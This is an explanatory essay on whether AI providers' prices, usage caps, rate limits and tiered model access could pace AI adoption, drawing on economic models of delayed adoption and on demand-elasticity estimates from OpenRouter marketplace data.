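# Prices, usage limits and tiered access as ways to pace the adoption of AI

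## What the levers are and what it means to pace adoption

Pacing the adoption of AI means deliberately changing how fast, or in what order, people and organisations come to use it. Companies that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), already have levers that might do this. They set prices, limit how much each customer may use, and decide who gets the strongest models. These began as ordinary business decisions, and whether anyone could use them to pace adoption depends a good deal on how each one works.

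Total use is the number of users multiplied by the average use per user, and a lever can change one without the other. Suppose an office of 50 people makes 100 requests a day. The total falls to 60 if 20 people stop using the tool, or if all 50 stay and make 1.2 requests each instead of 2. Fewer people use AI only in the first case. Some levers have little effect on either quantity and instead change the kind of use, meaning what people can do with a model once they have it.

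### Adoption and development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies used the word "pacing" for the development of AI rather than its adoption, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories were concerned about the building of stronger models, especially once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

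Many signatories of the statement want more use of AI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions to the statement, including one from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth thinks almost everyone who signed wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but does not want superintelligence in 2027. Dean Ball, a signatory, agreed, and had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still faster than today's. So a person can consistently favour pacing development while hoping that adoption speeds up, or the reverse.

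Slowing adoption is also different in practice from slowing development. A company could triple its prices and still train its next model, and existing models would keep spreading for years even if every company stopped training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Small firms face other obstacles, such as a lack of technical staff and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems. A price rise or usage limit would probably matter most where there are few other obstacles, as in software, and have little effect in a hospital still waiting for regulatory approval.

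The motives for pacing development and adoption overlap. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a security test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that development may need pacing to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same reason could apply to slowing adoption, since a company that holds back a finished model from most customers gives society some of that time without slowing its own research.

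### Prices

Models read and write text in tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, the interface through which their software calls it, and they pay for each token, with a higher rate for output than for input. In late September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and exactly a hundredth of those prices for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. In an example from Anthropic, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 62.5 cents in tokens.

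A token price mainly affects how much each person uses AI, because every additional task costs money. It can also change the number of users, since a start-up whose product needs a million tokens per customer may be viable only if the price is low enough. Providers can also vary the price by speed. Anthropic charges half price for batch work, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, and double for a faster mode of some models. A provider could therefore raise the price of urgent work without raising the price of work that can wait. However, it cannot use a token price to charge more for harmful uses, such as writing a fraudulent email, than for harmless ones, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

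A monthly subscription price mostly affects how many people use a service, or at least how many pay for it, because once someone has paid, each message costs nothing extra until they reach a limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists US plans at $8, $20 and $200 a month, in addition to a free tier.

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) models a seller whose customers use an LLM for many tasks and value each task differently. Under its assumptions about how tokens produce value, a single number, roughly the customer's overall demand for computation, summarises these differences. The seller can then offer a menu of token budgets and let customers choose among them. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article, Smolin explained that the seller in this setting cannot see how a buyer spends tokens across tasks. Such menus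 are awkward for pacing adoption because they separate customers by how much they want to use and what they will pay for it, and neither is a good guide to whether their use is risky or valuable to anyone else.

### Limits on quantity and length

A rate limit restricts bursts of use by capping requests or tokens over a short period, usually a minute. OpenAI applies its limits to whole organisations and projects rather than individual people, so they restrict how much each customer uses but have little effect on the number of customers. One of its rules also restricts how fast use grows. Once a customer's traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, that customer should increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This protects servers from surges, but it still allows traffic to grow fivefold in an hour, so it would not slow a company adopting AI over months.

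Monthly spending ceilings restrict total use much more tightly than per-minute limits do. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a maximum of 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on its Fable models for customers on Start, the lowest standard tier. Using that much costs $10 a minute at the list price of Fable 5.1. These customers may spend only $500 in a calendar month, so at the maximum rate they would reach the ceiling in 50 minutes. On the Scale tier, which has higher per-minute limits and a $200,000 ceiling, it would take a little under two days. Anyone who wanted to restrain total use would lower the monthly ceiling and could leave the per-minute limit unchanged.

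That monthly ceiling is a usage cap, a limit on how much a customer, subscriber or employee may use over hours, a week or a month. Most of Anthropic's paid plans have one cap that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and some have a separate weekly cap for Fable. Caps limit how much each person uses, and they affect almost entirely heavy users, since a person who asks three questions a day never reaches one. Free users reach them sooner, and some respond by subscribing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the limits for free users could vary by market and with system conditions, so OpenAI already has a way to ration use more tightly in one country than in another. Employers can also set their own caps below the provider's.

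Some usage caps raise the price of further use instead of stopping it. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who reach a cap can continue at the ordinary API price if they have switched that option on and have money in the account. For them, the price of the next message rises from zero to the full token rate. The cap is a fixed limit only for subscribers who will not or cannot pay more.

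A context limit is the most text a model will take in at once, or the length above which it costs more. It restricts uses that involve a lot of text, such as work on whole codebases, long case files and conversations that run for days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts about a million tokens but doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one 1,000 tokens longer costs $5.46. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Context limits are a weak lever for slowing adoption, because customers can often split a long job into shorter ones, and Claude can automatically summarise the earlier part of a long conversation to make room.

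### Capability tiers

A capability tier limits a stronger model or a particular function to some customers. Access may depend on payment, as when OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 Pro for its Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. It may also require the company's approval, so that payment alone does not guarantee it. In Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use before it relaxes the model's refusals or, at the highest level, grants access to specialised models.

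A company can restrict access to a model without charging more for it. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Mythos 5.1, a limited-availability model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers need approval to use it and cannot get access by offering to pay more. Fable 5.1, which is open to ordinary customers, has the same standard price.

These tiers affect how many users a particular model has and what they use it for. They also let a provider choose the order in which groups get access, which a general price or cap cannot do. Opening a model to chosen groups first and to others later is called staged release.

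### Why providers pull the levers

The reasons providers give for their limits have little to do with how fast society adopts AI. OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and keep its servers from overloading. Anthropic cites misuse and capacity, and says its limits also help customers avoid spending more than they meant to.

Providers usually use prices to increase adoption. TSE points out that developers pay a flat rate per token, which in theory is what a seller would charge to maximise the total value created rather than its own profit, and reads this as a sign that providers are putting growth first. That inference is shaky, because flat rates are also simple to bill and not all API prices are flat: Anthropic, for example, negotiates volume discounts with some large customers. The article's other evidence is more persuasive. The cost of capability at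 the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market. This is a fall in the quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed level of capability. A provider could therefore speed up adoption without changing its list prices, by offering a better model at the same price each year.

Competition also pushes prices down. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% three weeks after releasing it. The company credited more efficient systems, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also cited pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

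Providers' motives are harder to infer when they tighten access. In *Starving Genies*, the software engineer Kent Beck noticed that several companies had cut their usage limits at about the same time. He reasoned that because the companies have different chips and data centres, the shared cause must be investors who want to see a path to profit. A reader replied that long automated sessions had suffered more than single requests, which looks like a shortage of computing capacity. The reader may well be right. The timing fits both explanations, because a surge in demand would also reach every provider at once.

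Almost all the evidence about prices, usage limits and tiered access comes from cases where someone changed them for reasons other than pacing adoption. Those reasons matter little to a user who hits a cap and stops work, but they matter a great deal when interpreting the evidence. If a provider tightens limits because demand is surging, use may keep rising afterwards, and this could be mistaken for proof that limits have no effect. A price cut may coincide with a better model or a rival's price cut, which would explain some of the growth that follows.

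### Elasticity and leakage

Economists use elasticities to measure how much use changes when the price changes. Two elasticities matter here, and confusing them can make a price rise appear to curb use far more than it does.

- Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in use of one model when its own price changes by one percent.
- Market elasticity is the percentage change in use of all models together when all their prices change by one percent.

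Leakage connects them. It is the share of the use cut at a restricted model that reappears at other models or through other channels.

In an invented example, a provider raises the price of its model by 20%, and use of that model falls from 100 units to 60. Of the 40 lost units, 30 move to rivals, and customers give up the other 10. The own-price elasticity is −40% divided by 20%, or −2, which is a strong response, but total use falls by only 10 units. Leakage, the share of lost use that moves to rivals, is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

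Now suppose, still inventing, that there is just one rival, that it also starts at 100 units, that its customers behave in the same way, and that it raises its price by 20% as well. Each model loses 40 units and picks up 30 from the other, so each ends at 90. Use across the market goes from 200 to 180, a fall of 10% for a price rise of 20%, which gives a market elasticity of −0.5. In this symmetrical case there is a shortcut:

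market elasticity = own-price elasticity × (1 − leakage) = −2 × 0.25 = −0.5

In real markets, rivals differ in size and quality, and a joint price rise by the large companies does not affect models that customers run on their own machines. Still, the arithmetic shows how customers can be very sensitive to the price of any one model but not very sensitive to the price of AI as a whole.

How much leakage matters depends on what the pacing is for. If the aim is to give workers in some trade time to adjust, it matters little which company's model does their tasks, so 75% leakage cancels most of the effect. If the aim is to prevent wide access to a dangerous capability for six months, customers who move to a weaker model are doing what the policy intended, and only leakage to an equally capable model counts against it. Measuring leakage in tokens can also mislead, because two models may need very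 different numbers of tokens for the same job.

Evidence is therefore needed on three questions. The first is how much use responds when a provider changes a price, a cap or a tier, and whether the number of users changes or the use per user. The second is how much of the lost use moves to other models and other channels. The third is who is allowed to decide. In the invented example, a single provider removed 10 units from the market and two acting together removed 20, but an elasticity cannot show whether competitors are allowed to act together or whether a government is allowed to make them.

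## Economic theory: when slower adoption helps and which lever suits

Slower adoption makes people wait longer for something useful. Economists have given two main reasons to slow it anyway. Delay can let people discover a technology's harms before society depends on it, and it can give displaced workers time to move to other jobs.

### Waiting to learn about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses. They call this outcome a disaster, though they include harms well short of catastrophe, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In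 one of their examples, language models are in use throughout secondary education and may be impossible to remove, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability. In the main version of the model, it is at least as large as everything the affected sector produces with the technology. A sector should then switch only when

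this year's gain from switching > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss from being stuck

The gain from adopting the technology grows as it improves, and each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Every sector therefore switches eventually, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

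In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

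Faster improvement can justify adopting a technology later, because it makes a disaster worse and makes distant output so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. At the paper's discount rate of 4% a year, lasting damage that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The 60-year figure is so high largely because 3.8% is close to 4%. The speed of learning matters even more. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in under 12 years at 2.6% growth. For the formula to give a delay of a few months, harms would have to become visible within months.

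Changing other assumptions weakens or reverses the result. If every sector can switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it becomes better. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-improving technology should spread faster. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

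In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would adopt early when it should adopt late. A tax on use can correct both problems if each sector pays for the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but cannot change the order. To change the order, the authors suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, and they find that combining this with a tax works better than either policy alone.

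A token price is much like the single tax, because a provider charges the same rate whatever the customer does with the tokens. Staged release is closer to the sector restriction if the company decides the order of release by potential harm.

### Time for displaced workers

The second argument for delay does not depend on uncertainty about harm. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) assume that people who lose their work to automation are slow to find a new occupation, often going through unemployment or retraining, and cannot borrow much against their future earnings. Money in the first few years is therefore worth more to them than to the firm, which discounts future income at the market interest rate. The firm ignores this difference and automates too quickly.

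A government that could give these workers enough money to get through the transition would not need to slow automation for this reason. Beraja and Zorzi assume that governments cannot do this, and find that a temporary tax on automation then makes the economy more efficient, even if the government does not care about equality. In their model of the US economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of automation, roughly the time it takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 years to 22.

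Slowing adoption gives displaced workers the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but its size is very uncertain, since Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4% in an earlier version of the paper. Slowing adoption is beneficial in both versions. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements instead would cost about $20,000 for the average worker, and the total would far exceed what the US budgets for its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

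Their tax applies to investment in technology that replaces workers. A higher token price is a less targeted way to get the same effect, because it would also discourage uses that make workers more productive, such as a nurse looking up drug interactions.

### What delay costs

A columnist in the Oman Observer (*The right way to regulate AI*) accepted that a pause may be advisable but pointed out that it would also delay AI's benefits, so fears about harm should rest on more than speculation. Beraja and Zorzi find a version of this drawback, since slower adoption leaves everyone except the displaced workers slightly worse off.

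Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on how much people learn during it. Suppose an AI tool would bring an industry $10 million a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, which would cost $400 million once the industry can no longer do without the tool. If waiting a year is certain to reveal any flaw, it avoids an expected loss of $40 million, which is more than the $10 million given up by waiting. If the year has only a 20% chance of revealing the flaw, waiting avoids an expected loss of just $8 million and is not worthwhile.

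In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology at the same speed however few sectors have adopted it. The strongest objection is probably that people often learn about a technology by using it. They defend the assumption as a simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also say that early adoption might help people learn about misuse or safe use. If so, it would make sense to try the technology in a few sectors first, and holding everyone back would waste time.

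The Oman Observer column gives the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer and was eventually banned. Delaying the first sales by a year or two would probably not have revealed this damage, because it came from decades of heavy use, but slower growth in use would have limited the damage done before anyone noticed. Limiting use can therefore help even when people would learn nothing from a short delay.

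### Prices or quantities

A company or government that has decided to slow AI adoption could raise the price and let customers decide how much to use, or fix the quantity and let them decide what to use it for. If it knew exactly how customers would respond, the choice would not matter, because it would know what quantity each price would lead to. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which is better when the response is uncertain.

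His argument concerns a good that is costly to produce and brings a benefit, such as clean air. In the case of AI, the good is restraint, meaning use that people give up. The cost of restraint is what that use was worth to them, and the benefit is the harm it prevents. With fairly small uncertainty, his result is

advantage of prices over quantities = σ² ÷ (2C″²) × (C″ + B″)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of a little more restraint. C″ measures how quickly that cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit of a little more restraint falls. A price is better if the cost rises faster than the benefit falls, and a quantity limit is better if the benefit falls faster. Uncertainty about the benefit hurts both methods equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost.

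Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, since some airlines can spare planes more cheaply than others. It would still be better than offering a price and waiting to see how many flights the airlines provide, because too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless.

The most suitable lever depends on how AI use causes harm. Servers fail if they get more requests than they can handle, so a rate limit suits them better than a price. The harm from displacing workers probably rises more evenly with use, which favours a price. With a dangerous capability, a handful of malicious users could do most of the damage, so halving everyone's use would not help much. A capability tier that keeps those users out would suit better.

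Some assumed elasticities show how far a price can miss its target. If the elasticity is constant, and e is its size without the minus sign, then

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^−e

Doubling the price cuts use by about 43% if the elasticity is 0.8 and by about 73% if it is 1.9. A company that doubled its price to halve use would cut use too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

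A binding cap could halve use whether the price elasticity of demand is 0.8 or 1.9, but the company would not know how much value its customers lost. To halve use by raising the price instead, it would have to charge 138% more if the elasticity is 0.8 and 44% more if it is 1.9. At a starting price of $10 per million tokens, customers would give up use worth as much as $23.80 per million tokens in the first case and $14.40 in the second.

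That calculation assumes that customers give up their least valuable use first. A cap on each customer does not ensure this, because it can stop a heavy user in the middle of important work while leaving a light user free to make trivial requests. A price lets each customer cut the use they value least. Weitzman found that, for a similar reason, prices become more attractive when there are many independent producers. However, a price favours customers with more money, whose use may not be more valuable to society.

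Real usage caps also fix total use less firmly than Weitzman's quantities do, because they apply to each subscriber. If a million subscribers may each send 100 messages a day, the total limit is 100 million a day. If another 500,000 people subscribe, it rises to 150 million, even though the cap hasn't changed. Caps control total use even less when customers can pay to exceed them or switch to another provider.

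The choice between prices and limits would matter less if mistakes were easy to correct, and Weitzman's comparison becomes irrelevant if the planner can adjust continually and everyone responds at once. AI companies can change a price in a day, but customers may need months to rewrite software or change suppliers. A company that judged a price rise by the first week's use could easily conclude that the rise had no effect and raise the price again.

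### Why providers sell budgets and tiers

Providers already combine prices and quantity limits, but they set both with profit in mind and without knowing what each customer's work is worth. TSE describes three kinds of contract that can be best for the provider: a wallet of credits that customers spend until it runs out, a minimum monthly spend in return for cheaper tokens, and a subscription fee combined with a price per token.

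Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their work on menu pricing, compare what a monopolist would offer with what would create the most value. Value is highest when every task that is worth anything gets some tokens, up to the point where another token would cost more to process than it adds. A monopolist offers most customers less, because customers who would have paid for its expensive plan would choose the cheap one if it were too good.

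In one version of the model, customers differ in how much they value each task and in how many tasks they have. The monopolist treats each customer as if their value were

w − (1 − F(w)) ÷ f(w)

where w is the customer's true value, F(w) is the share of customers with values up to w, and f(w) is the density of customers at that value. It does not serve anyone for whom this comes to zero or less. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula becomes 2w − 1. The bottom half of customers then get nothing, a customer at 0.75 gets the quality that would be efficient for one at 0.5, and only the customer at the very top gets the efficient amount.

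Real providers are less strict. They offer free tiers, want to grow and have competitors. According to TSE, customers who place a low value on AI will move to cheap open-source models and those who place a high value on it will stay with premium ones, so a proprietary company does best to cut prices for those in the middle. Competition therefore speeds up adoption among the customers most likely to leave.

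These menus limit use by customers who gain little from AI and barely restrict those who gain most, so the resulting pace of adoption may not match the one society would choose. A company that automates a whole department may be among those who gain most, yet it is the kind of customer Beraja and Zorzi would want to slow down. Even a price equal to the provider's cost of processing a token would be efficient only if nobody else were affected, because it leaves out harm to other people.

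Providers can also change use through defaults. A reasoning model generates tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and the provider usually decides how many it may use unless the customer changes the setting. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets both a token price and a default allowance. In this model, at any given price, the user finds either no default acceptable or a continuous range of defaults acceptable. Within that range, the provider could lower the default and reduce use per user without losing the customer. The paper's experiments used two small models on maths and science problems, so they support the assumed link between tokens and accuracy but provide little evidence about how people respond to defaults.

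### When higher prices hurt displaced workers

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how expensive AI could hurt the workers it competes with. In the paper's main model, a country buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector either adopt it or do not, and those that adopt no longer need unskilled workers. These workers move into the rest of the economy, which pushes down their wages. If the monopolist then raises its price, firms keep using AI as long as it is still cheaper than going back to unskilled workers. The jobs do not return, but the firms' products become more expensive, so the workers' lower wages buy even less. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

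Suppose a call centre replaces staff who cost $100,000 a year with AI that costs $30,000. If the price of the AI doubles to $60,000, the call centre still has no reason to rehire anyone, and its customers pay more. It would rehire only if the AI cost more than staff. That might happen at $80,000 instead of $100,000, because the displaced workers now have to accept lower wages.

The monopolist can charge each firm both for each unit of use and for access. It typically raises these fees until firms are only just willing to keep the technology. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. A government that tried to control adoption through token prices alone would face the same problem with subscriptions and minimum-spend contracts.

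The assumption that AI is imported matters because it means the monopolist's profits leave the country. It fits most countries better than the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton think it may also be a useful approximation where domestic profits do not circulate widely. The result is also less certain if skilled and unskilled workers cannot easily replace each other in the rest of the economy, because unskilled workers may then gain from higher fees.

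This is consistent with Beraja and Zorzi, whose tax discourages firms from automating. A price rise can protect jobs if it comes before firms replace their staff, or if it is large enough to make them return to human workers. A moderate rise after firms have replaced their staff may only raise costs.

### A token tax and who keeps the money

A government could raise the price of AI by taxing tokens. If providers passed on the whole tax, customers would cut their use by as much as they would if providers raised prices by the same amount, but the extra money would go to the government instead of the providers. For example, if a $10 tax doubled the price of a million tokens to $20, the government would collect $10 on every million tokens customers still bought.

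| | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold after the price doubles | 57 million | 27 million |
| Private price rise: provider's revenue | $1,149 | $536 |
| Token tax: provider's revenue | $574 | $268 |
| Token tax: government's revenue | $574 | $268 |

The provider's revenue was $1,000 before the change. With the tax, the government could spend its share on the people who lose from automation. A private price rise gives that money to the provider instead, which could make the provider want to slow adoption for reasons unrelated to society's welfare.

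Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, see token taxes mainly as a way to raise revenue if AI greatly reduces income from work. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the paper.) In their model, tax revenue pays for an equal cash transfer to everyone. They recommend taxing tokens only when the final user is a consumer, because taxing business inputs makes production less efficient.

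That exemption for business use would make the tax nearly useless for slowing the displacement of workers. The tax would fall on a person planning a holiday with a chatbot but not on a company that replaced its support staff with AI. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss taxing technology that replaces workers, to steer companies towards technology that helps workers. They think similar reasoning applies to token taxes, but that this kind of steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value. A tax meant to pace adoption would therefore have to cover business use, which their revenue tax exempts, and come early, before the revenue tax becomes important.

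A government could also let providers raise prices and then tax the extra profit. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing profits above the level needed to attract investment does not discourage useful activity. Those profits are hard to identify, however, since a high return may be a reward for taking a risk.

Tokens are also awkward to tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports David Friedman's objections to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban. The tax on a million tokens would be the same whether they produced spam or valuable legal analysis. Providers also divide text into tokens differently. According to the newsletter, Mandarin needs two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages need 10 to 15 times as many. These ratios vary between models, but any flat tax per token would charge some people more for the same work because of the language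 they speak. It would also reward providers for counting fewer, larger tokens, which would reduce the tax without reducing use.

### What theory cannot settle without measurements

Both elasticities in the table could hold in the same market. Suppose 1.9 is the own-price elasticity of one provider's model and 0.8 is the market elasticity. A provider that doubled its price alone would lose almost half its revenue, though it would also save on processing. If all providers doubled their prices together, their combined revenue would rise by 15% while total use fell by 43%. No company would then want to slow adoption on its own, but the industry would profit from an agreement to do so. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such an agreement was responsible pacing or price fixing.

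If the market elasticity were above 1, a joint price rise would also reduce revenue, and this suspicion would be weaker. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether the elasticity is that high. It is also not enough to determine whether a higher price would make some people stop using AI or make everyone use it a little less. The difference matters for jobs, because firms that never adopt AI keep their staff, while firms that only write shorter prompts may not. Applying Weitzman's rule also requires an estimate of how quickly the cost of restraint rises, which depends on demand. These estimates have to come from records of what customers did when prices changed or differed.

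## Demand estimates from marketplace records

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of AI models through a single API. It publishes each model's prices and daily token use, and economists have used these records to estimate how demand for AI responds to price. The more careful estimates mostly suggest that when the price of one product rises by 1%, its use falls by about 0.7% to 1.1%. None of them measures the market elasticity, which is how much total AI use would change if every provider raised prices together.

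### Why prices and token counts can mislead

The simplest approach is to compare the use of cheap and expensive models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) did this using OpenRouter's data on more than 100 trillion tokens. It found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06, and described demand as relatively insensitive to price.

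Comparing prices and use across models does not show how much price affects use, because better models usually cost more. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and was used over 8,000 times as much. Quality raises both price and use, which hides much of the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of quality and price.

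They also had a commercial interest in the subject. Three of the five worked for OpenRouter, which takes about 5% of what customers spend, and the other two worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. One of their conclusions is that developers should stay flexible and use several models, which OpenRouter's service lets them do. But these interests have no obvious bearing on the price comparison, and they had better price data than outsiders because they could see what customers paid after discounts for reused text.

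It would be more informative to follow one model as its price changes, since its quality stays the same. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of OpenRouter, pointed out that measuring the response to price requires such changes. Closed models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private, rarely change price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the weekly frequency of price changes, weighted by model use, was 10.5% for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones. At that rate, a closed model's price would change about once every two years, but most closed models do not last that long. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that four large developers typically retire a model version after 16 months.

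Use can also change sharply while the price stays the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic never changed the model's price. If it had raised the price that month, the increase would have appeared to cause the loss.

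### Comparing hosts of the same model

Open-weight models offer a way around some of these problems. Any company with enough computing power can host one and sell access to it, so customers can often buy the same model from several hosts at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate an elasticity. (Fradkin also works for Amazon, and two other members of the team work for Microsoft. Both companies sell access to models.)

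They had records from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter's open-weight models alone. Each of the 32,539 observations is one host's sales of one model on one day. In simplified form, their equation is

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + effect of that model on that day + effect of that host for that model

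Here β is the elasticity. The effect for each model on each day controls for anything that makes the model more popular at every host, such as a favourable review. The host effect controls for a host's lasting advantages, such as reliability. The remaining variation shows whether a host sells more of a model, compared with other hosts, when its price is relatively low.

The estimated elasticity depends heavily on the controls. When Demirer and colleagues controlled only for the date and the measured features of each service, it was −0.55. Adding an effect for each model, which accounts for its quality, gave −1.08, and the full equation gave −1.11. This last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5.

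An elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly small for hosts selling the same model. It implies that a host charging 10% more than its rivals loses about 10% of its use, whereas it would lose nearly all of it if customers always looked for the best price. Many customers probably don't compare hosts often. Some of the response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software chooses the host, partly on price, unless the customer picks one.

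The controls cannot fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. A host may cut its price because it has spare capacity, or raise it because demand is strong. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not eliminate this problem.

### Why the host estimate is only a ceiling

When a host raises its price, some of the use it loses moves to other hosts and models, so the market elasticity should be smaller than 1.11 in magnitude. If 50% of the lost use moves, it would be about −0.56, and if 90% moves, about −0.11.

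The equation cannot show which is closer to the truth. If every host of a model cut its price on the same day and total use doubled, the equation's term for that model on that day would absorb the whole increase. The estimate therefore describes how customers divide their use between hosts, and gives almost no information about how much they would use in total if all prices changed.

Demirer and colleagues considered whether AI would show the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total consumption of it. For AI, this would mean that more efficient models increase total spending on computing, which requires a market elasticity above 1 in size. Their host-level estimate is only just above 1, so they concluded that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. Even if the true host-level figure were 1.5, the market elasticity would be below 1 if more than about a third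 of the use a host lost moved elsewhere in the market. The industry would then profit from a joint price rise, so the suspicion of price fixing would remain.

The ceiling applies only to short-run responses. A firm may take months to decide whether to build a product around AI, and a brief price change is unlikely to affect that decision. Demirer and colleagues accept that years of falling prices may increase use much more than daily price changes do, so the long-run market elasticity could be above 1.

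### The price gap between open and closed models

Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models accounted for only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Benchmarks may not measure something customers value, or customers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

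Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and a comparable open one costs $1.30. A customer who stays with the closed model is already turning down an 87% saving. If the closed provider doubles its price, the saving rises to about 93%, which may not change the customer's mind. But in dollars it rises from $8.70 to $18.70 per million tokens, which a company that uses billions of tokens would surely notice.

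The Azure records suggest that firms are more willing to try other models than to switch to them. The share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. They could probably switch faster than firms that had never tried an alternative, so their reliance on one model at current prices is weak evidence of how they would react to a large price increase.

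### Grouping models to get more price variation

In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to include closed models as well. The thesis covers 53 models over 27 weeks from August 2025. Only 0.02% of the variation in their prices came from individual models changing price over time. Lisk therefore grouped each provider's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value) and used the average price customers paid for each, which raised the share from changes over time to 23%.

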